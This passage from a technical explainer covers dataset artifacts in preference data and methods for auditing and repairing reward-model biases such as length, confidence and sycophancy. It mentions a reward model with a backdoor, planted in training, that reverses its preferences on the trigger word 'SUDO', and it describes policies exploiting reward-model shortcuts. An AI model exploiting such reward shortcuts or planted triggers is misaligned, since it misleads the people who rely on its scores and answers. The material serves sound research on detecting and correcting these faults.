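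The test is easy enough to run while a dataset is still being built. *Jamp* (2023), which introduces a Japanese dataset about time and tense, describes running it on examples generated from templates, then changing words and templates to remove the links it found. *CKBP v2* (2023), which introduces a dataset of common-sense statements, reports 83 suspicious words out of 3,852, excluding words that occurred fewer than 20 times.

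### Is every correlation an artifact?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. "Amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but "far from amazing" is not praise. They therefore consider every correlation the test finds between a single word and a label spurious, whatever its source.

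Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that removing these correlations would not remove every shortcut. They give a training set of four short reviews:

- "very good": positive
- "very bad": negative
- "not good": negative
- "not bad": positive

Each word occurs once with each label, so the dataset passes the single-word test. A model can still memorise the pairs and then misclassify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean that each pair appeared equally often with both labels, which would leave the model nothing to learn.

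They also argue that some correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows only that someone received one should guess that the person is pleased. If designers balanced their data until receiving a gift no longer predicted happiness, a model couldn't learn this default from it.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, instead considers whether changing a word would change the label. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. "Pizza" and "delicious" then both predict a positive review, and with enough examples the z test flags both. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, but replacing "delicious" with "greasy" makes it negative. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews from customers who prefer sushi, while "delicious" is part of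 what makes the review positive.

A word can also pass the test and still affect the label. If reviewers used negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, neither "not" nor "delicious" would predict the sentiment by itself, even though changing either word could reverse it. Eisenstein points out that such balance is very rare in real language, so almost any word will show some correlation in a large enough dataset.

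Much of this dispute comes from different intended tasks. Gardner and colleagues have a good case when a dataset is meant to test whether a model can combine words, because a word that gives away the label lets the model answer without combining them. A company that sorts ordinary film reviews has no such reason to hide the link between "amazing" and praise. Schwartz and Stanovsky are right that balancing can't remove every shortcut without removing the task, but they accept that it can reduce some. Eisenstein's question is the most useful one to ask about a flagged word, although answering it requires knowledge of the task that isn't in the statistics.

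*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) defines artifacts in a way more closely tied to the collection process. A feature is an artifact if it correlates with the label in the collected data but would not in ideal data for the task. Ideal data is usually too expensive to collect, but a partial substitute is to compare data that different people collected, or that the same people collected under different conditions.

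### Splitting the data by annotator, site or wave

For a split test, researchers hold out all the examples from one annotator, site or recruitment wave and train a model on the rest. They compare its accuracy on the held-out group with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. A large drop suggests that the model relied on something particular to the groups it trained on, as Geva and colleagues found for the annotators of OpenBookQA. The held-out examples may also be harder, so Geva and colleagues checked whether adding a few of them to the training data improved accuracy.

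Researchers can also compare the labels without training a model. For preference data, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether raters' choices shifted suddenly when the instructions, the response models or the vendor's policies changed, and whether they drifted within a session.

Rater identifiers matter even for this simple comparison. Suppose raters chose the longer response in 60% of 2,000 comparisons before new instructions and in 52% of 2,000 after them. If every choice were independent, the 8-point difference would be about 5 standard errors. But if each rater made 67 comparisons, each figure would come from only about 30 people.

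One person's choices tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05, dividing the number of comparisons in each set by 1 + (67 − 1) × 0.05, or 4.3, gives the number of independent comparisons that would provide the same information. The difference is then only about 2.5 standard errors. Without identifiers, an analyst couldn't make this correction and could mistake the habits of a few people for an effect of the instructions.

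Splitting the data can't separate the effects of conditions that change together, as recruitment wave and education did in Community Alignment. Collectors can reduce this problem by giving some of the same items to both groups, and by testing new instructions on a random half of the raters before adopting them for everyone.

Split tests also miss habits that all the groups share, and Gardner and colleagues point out that adding more annotators doesn't cancel these out. The recorded groups also don't always match the differences that matter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were. One person gave two differently worded requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor harm ratings of 100 and 0 out of 100. Repeated and reworded items can reveal this kind of inconsistency, which splitting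 raters by age or politics would not.

### Predicting the preferred response from style alone

Researchers can test preference data by training a simple classifier to predict which responses were preferred, using only measures of style such as length and punctuation. Its accuracy on held-out data shows how well someone could predict the preferences without reading the responses.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used this test on their own benchmark for reward models. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one response that met the asker's personal criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The two kinds of response might therefore differ in style as well as in how well they suited the person. One classifier used the frequencies of 150 function words, meaning grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Another used five measures:

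- number of tokens
- average sentence length
- variety of vocabulary
- density of punctuation
- number of sentences

Across three subject areas, the classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that style can't reliably distinguish the responses. But the classifiers did find a usable signal, so the paper's other conclusion, that the benchmark has no exploitable stylistic shortcut, is too strong. The six standard reward models in the study averaged between 54% and 71% over the same three areas, so a model that used only style could score about as well as some of them. This doesn't show that the reward models used style, because only the classifiers had trained on the benchmark's responses.

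Ma and colleagues also had another language model paraphrase every response. The average accuracy of the six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that they didn't depend much on the exact wording. But paraphrasing can preserve length and sentence structure, and the researchers did not retrain the style classifiers on the paraphrases.

Style is difficult to separate from content even with function words. For example, a response that addresses someone's circumstances may use "you" and "your" more often because of its content. A classifier that scores near 50% may still have missed differences, because it can only use features that somebody chose to measure. Movva and colleagues' automatic search for differences between responses can suggest features that were left out.

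## Auditing a trained model and checking a repair

A dataset can contain an artifact that the finished model hardly uses, as with the speaker labels that Singh added to film reviews. A model can also learn a preference in pretraining, which no test of its preference data would reveal. Developers therefore need to test the reward model and the policy as well as the data, and to retest both models after attempting a repair.

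### Searching for preferences nobody suspected

If auditors already suspect a feature, they can build counterfactual pairs for it and compare the reward model's choices with people's, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for five features. Finding a preference that nobody has thought of is harder. Methods for this include regressions and sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use on preference data. Verhoeven and colleagues also list a more recent method, the evolutionary search with language models that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) present in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*.

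An evolutionary search keeps the best candidates from each round and varies them for the next. For a reward model, a candidate could be a description such as "ends with a question", and a good candidate would reliably raise the score.

Some candidates will do well by luck, as in Gardner and colleagues' test of single words. If auditors tested 1,000 features that have no effect on the score, on 200 pairs each, about 20 would still win at least 57.5% of their pairs, and a search would keep them. Testing all the selected features on new prompts removes nearly all such flukes.

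New prompts don't help if the responses in each pair differ in more than the feature being tested. A language model that adds a closing question to a response may also make it longer or friendlier, and the reward model may be responding to that. Even if the closing question itself raises the score, that isn't necessarily a fault, since people may like closing questions too. Auditors can check whether they do by asking people to judge the same pairs.

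That comparison will miss an artifact that the judges share with the original raters. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result. If each rater's judgment is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors behind a response, and raters differ enough, then one can recover the factors that all of them use. These are the intended factors only if the raters have no incidental factor in common, because the method can't distinguish a shared incidental factor from an intended one. If all the judges skim and pick the longer answer, their verdicts will agree with a reward model that prefers longer answers. Auditors would need some judges with the time and knowledge to check the content.

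### Inspecting internal features

Auditors who can read a reward model's activations can also look for signs that a particular score is unreliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this on four reward models. The researchers edited pairs of responses without meaning to change which one was better, and kept the cases in which the reward model reversed its choice. In some pairs, GPT-4o reworded the parts that most affected the score. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassurance, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", to the worse one. One of the four models also had a backdoor, planted during training, that reversed its preferences when the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt.

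The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then trained a small classifier to tell edited pairs from unedited ones using these features. For a Skywork reward model and a set of safety comparisons, the classifier recognised reworded pairs with 94.6% accuracy, while one that used the raw activations scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Across all the models, edits and datasets, accuracy with the autoencoder features ranged from 78.6% to 100%.

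The classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording rather than instability, because GPT-4o had rewritten every reworded pair and none of the comparison pairs. That would be a collection artifact in the audit itself. Rewordings that did not change the reward model's choice would be a better comparison.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs contain a harmful edit, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of edited pairs and 95% of ordinary ones. It will flag 95 edited pairs but also 495 ordinary ones, so only about 16% of its alarms will be correct.

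Suppressing the suspicious features also lowered the general accuracy of a reward model based on Qwen3 4B, measured on RewardBench 2, from 83.0% to between 58% and 60%. A gentler method, which learned a small correction to each score, left general accuracy nearly unchanged. It restored the right choice in more than 92% of the pairs with added phrases, but in only 33% of the reworded safety pairs and 59% of the reworded pairs about factual questions.

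### Separating length from content

Once auditors have confirmed a fault, developers can change the training data, the reward model or the reward the policy receives. Kim and colleagues changed the data to reduce a preference for long answers. They started with 50,000 comparisons in which the longer response had won, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses at different lengths while keeping the meaning. If a reference reward model reversed its ranking of a pair in more than half of that pair's rewritten comparisons, they attributed its original ranking to length. This happened for 47% of the pairs.

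They then trained the reward model on two kinds of example. The first pairs the shortened version of the former winner with its rival, which is about the same length, and labels the rival as better. The second pairs a response with an equally long version that has worse content, and labels the original as better. These examples are meant to teach the reward model to judge responses by their content rather than their length.

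The repair raised the reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The researchers also trained a policy against the repaired model. Its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 7B was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained against the original reward model, and its answers were little more than half as long.

After the repair, the reward model still performed at about chance, with an accuracy of 49.3% and an average of 50.6% on the first version of RewardBench. The repair removed a strong bias towards length but did not make the model good at recognising better answers. The policy's gain is more convincing, because a policy trained with another length correction wrote equally short answers and won only 12.2% of the time. The new labels are a further weakness, since many came from reversing a reward model's choices.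 Some readers may have preferred the longer response for its detail, and this method can teach a reward model to ignore that preference.

### Training on ties

Ties are pairs of equally good responses that differ in an incidental feature. Training on them moves the score gap d for that feature towards zero. A tie has a larger effect when the gap is larger, because the slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.5. The slope is 0 when the model already scores the responses equally, so the tie has no effect. It is 0.23 when the scores differ by 1 and 0.45 when they differ by 3.

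*Selective Tie Learning* proposes choosing ties on this basis. Developers first train a model on the ordinary comparisons, then measure the gap it gives each candidate tie. They add the ties with the largest gaps to the data and train a new model from the same starting point.

In one test, Llama 3.2 1B recommended one of two invented hotels. Which hotel was better depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in the training data but negatively in the test. The model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 ties chosen by this method, and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. In a second task, where the number of emojis was misleading, the scores were 68.4% and 59.3%.

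The researchers had invented the hotels, so they knew exactly which details were irrelevant and could make perfect ties. This is harder with ordinary responses, because changing a response's tone or length usually changes its content a little. If people wouldn't consider the two versions equally good, labeling them a tie teaches the model to ignore a real difference.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

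Developers can also alter a reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this by removing a feature from the activations just before the model computes its score. These activations form a list of numbers, h. For length, the researchers used correct answers to school maths problems, some concise and some padded. They averaged h over each group, took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to a length of 1. The result is a direction, p, that points from concise towards padded answers. They then replaced h with

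h − (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far h extends along p. After this change, the score can't depend on anything that varies only along p. It can still depend on length if other directions carry information about length too.

Removing the direction from an older reward model with a strong preference for long responses reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy across the five reward models in the study hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3%. Several of the newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for length, tended to penalise padded answers even when the concise alternative was wrong. Removing the direction reduced this fault too.

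The same method worked less predictably for confidence. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how strongly each reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its ability to identify the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in a Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in a Llama-based model, presumably because those directions also carried useful information. Removing only half of the component along those directions left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged.

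The repair did not work for sycophancy. When the researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this error without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. Agreement is often a legitimate cue, and the reward models didn't seem to represent the harmful kind separately.

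### When a repair strengthens another shortcut

A repair can make a model rely less on the feature it targets but more on a different one. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, showed this by adding two cues to each of six datasets. They treated one cue as known and the other as hidden, and trained BERT with three standard methods for reducing reliance on the known cue. One method, reweighting, gives less weight to training examples that a model could get right using the known cue alone.

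The table gives results for three of the tasks, and each cell compares ordinary training with reweighting. The cue columns show how often BERT's answer matched the one the cue suggested, where 50% means the cue had no influence.

| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy with neither cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sequence starts with the larger number | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
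| Which sequence has the larger sum of its first five numbers | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| What a pronoun refers to, using common sense | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100.0% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting worked almost perfectly on all three tasks when measured only by reliance on the known cue. But on the pronoun task, BERT switched entirely to the hidden cue and still could not do the task. A second method had the same effect on that task. The third, which makes a model less confident on examples with the known cue, reduced reliance on the hidden cue to 65.2%, but left more reliance on the known cue and did not improve accuracy.

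The difficulty of the intended task seems to explain much of the difference. BERT could learn to compare two numbers, so it could do that when the known cue stopped being useful. It couldn't learn the pronoun task, so the hidden cue was its only way to reduce training error. When Ravichander and colleagues planted no second cue, accuracy on the pronoun task still stayed close to 50%. Larger current models can do much harder tasks, but they will have the same problem wherever raters reward a quality that the model can't yet judge.

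### A length penalty that cost accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar failure in a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers started with Llama 3.2 3B and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The paper reports results for four copies of the model trained at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). At the strongest setting, every extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by 8 points. The paper divides the reward by a coefficient of 0.02, so the optimisation strength is β = 1/0.02 = 50. Under the formula for the best policy, making a response ten tokens shorter would then multiply its odds by e^40, if nothing else about it changed. The answers became only about a sixth shorter, so the 600 steps of training evidently stopped far short of that optimum.

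| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, with multiple-choice questions | no change | no change |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on open questions, and its stated confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

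According to the researchers, the penalty redirected training pressure from length to confidence. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to give it lower scores. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

This explanation fits the rise in confidence but may not account for the whole loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may also have left out intermediate steps that helped a small model reach the right answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the training with a reward model that doesn't favour confidence and checking whether accuracy still falls.

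It is also hard to predict which feature will take over. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, so one might have expected a length penalty to increase sycophancy. In the training experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly.

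### Why a fixed audit set cannot certify a repair

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. Training the policy then produces different responses, and the effect of the repair depends on which features occur together in those new responses.

The same repair can help one policy and harm another. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 1 point for being long and 1 point for being confident, and a repair removes the point for length. Base policy A writes long and short answers equally often, and half of each are confident. Base policy B writes long, hedged answers half the time and short, confident ones the other half. With β = 1, each point multiplies an answer's weight by e, or about 2.7.

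| | Long answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, original reward model | 73% | 73% |
| Policy A, repaired reward model | 50% | 73% |
| Policy B, original reward model | 50% | 50% |
| Policy B, repaired reward model | 27% | 73% |

In both cases, the share of long answers falls by 23 percentage points. The share of confident answers does not rise for policy A, but it rises by 23 points for policy B. For policy B, the bonus for length had been limiting the effect of the bonus for confidence, and the repair removed that limit. If needless length does a reader 1 unit of harm and unjustified confidence does 2, the repair reduces the average harm from policy A's answers by 0.23 units and increases the average harm from policy B's by 0.23.

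The reward model, the repair and the audit set are the same for both policies, so every score on the audit set is also the same. Adding more responses to the set or knowing the true quality of each one would not help, because none of this information shows which base policy the developers will train.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves the general result. It constructs four base policies for which everything measured on the audit set is identical, but one repair has four different outcomes:

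- Quality improves and no other incidental feature changes.
- Quality improves, but another incidental feature changes as well.
- Another incidental feature changes and quality does not improve.
- Quality falls although no other incidental feature changes, because the repair went too far.

Tests that only check which response scores higher also miss changes in scale. A repair that halves every score leaves the ranking unchanged but weakens optimisation as much as halving β would, and this alone could change the policy's behaviour.

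A published correction can appear to remove a bias in an audit but leave it in place when the reward model is used to select answers. The researchers retested a length correction by Huang and colleagues (2025) on five reward models. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, and best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On maths problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. Selecting answers with the corrected scores lowered the length-adjusted win rate for two reward models and raised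 it for two others.

Fein and colleagues' direction-removal method did better in the same kind of test. With 64 candidate answers per prompt, it reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. The fifth still got worse, so developers need to test the method on their own reward model.

### Testing the optimised policy's own answers

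*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes optimising a policy against the original reward model and again against the repaired one, then comparing the answers. Developers should measure the answers' quality and several incidental features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. The paper proves that these measurements can distinguish the four outcomes, provided they cover the incidental features that matter.

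The researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own retests. Another 12 reported better quality in the optimised policy's answers but did not report enough about how other features changed, so the bias may have shifted to one of them. The remaining 13 did not measure how quality changed after optimisation. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers, although length corrections are likely to affect it.

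This doesn't mean that the published repairs failed. Many may have worked, but their evidence is also compatible with a shifted bias.

A full reinforcement-learning run takes a lot of compute, so the paper suggests best-of-N sampling or a short training run instead. It recommends using at least two base policies from different model families, since the same repair can help one policy and harm another. Developers should also report how much the repair changed the spread of the scores.

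The test can't detect a shift to a feature that nobody measured, and an average can stay the same while a model becomes more confident on some questions and less on others. Quality is also much easier to measure for trivia than for advice or essays, where developers depend most on reward models because no program can check the answer. For those tasks, people who know which mistakes to look for need to judge the optimised policy's answers carefully.

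### An audit sequence for one suspected artifact

Suppose developers suspect that hurried raters favoured confident answers, and that the policy has become overconfident as a result.

1. **Test the data.** Check whether confident wording predicts the raters' choices among responses of similar length and accuracy. Compare raters, instructions and recruitment waves where the records allow it.
2. **Test the reward model.** Build pairs that differ only in confidence, some with right answers and some with wrong ones. Compare the model's choices with those of people who have had time to check the facts.
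3. **Test the policy.** Compare the base and trained policies on the same new prompts. If confidence has not risen, or has risen only where the answers are right, the artifact may need no repair.
4. **Choose a repair and set its limits in advance.** Decide which features to track, how to measure quality, and how large a loss would rule the repair out.
5. **Retest the reward model.** Repeat the paired test with new examples, and check general accuracy and the spread of the scores. Reject a repair that fails here, but don't accept one merely because it passes.
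6. **Optimise again and compare.** Use the original and repaired reward models on at least two base policies, with the same training budget and several random seeds. Measure confidence, length, sycophancy and accuracy in the new answers. With 1,000 independent answers from each version, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points in a feature that appears half the time could easily be chance.

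If confidence falls but another feature rises and accuracy does not improve, the developers should suspect that feature next and return to the first step.
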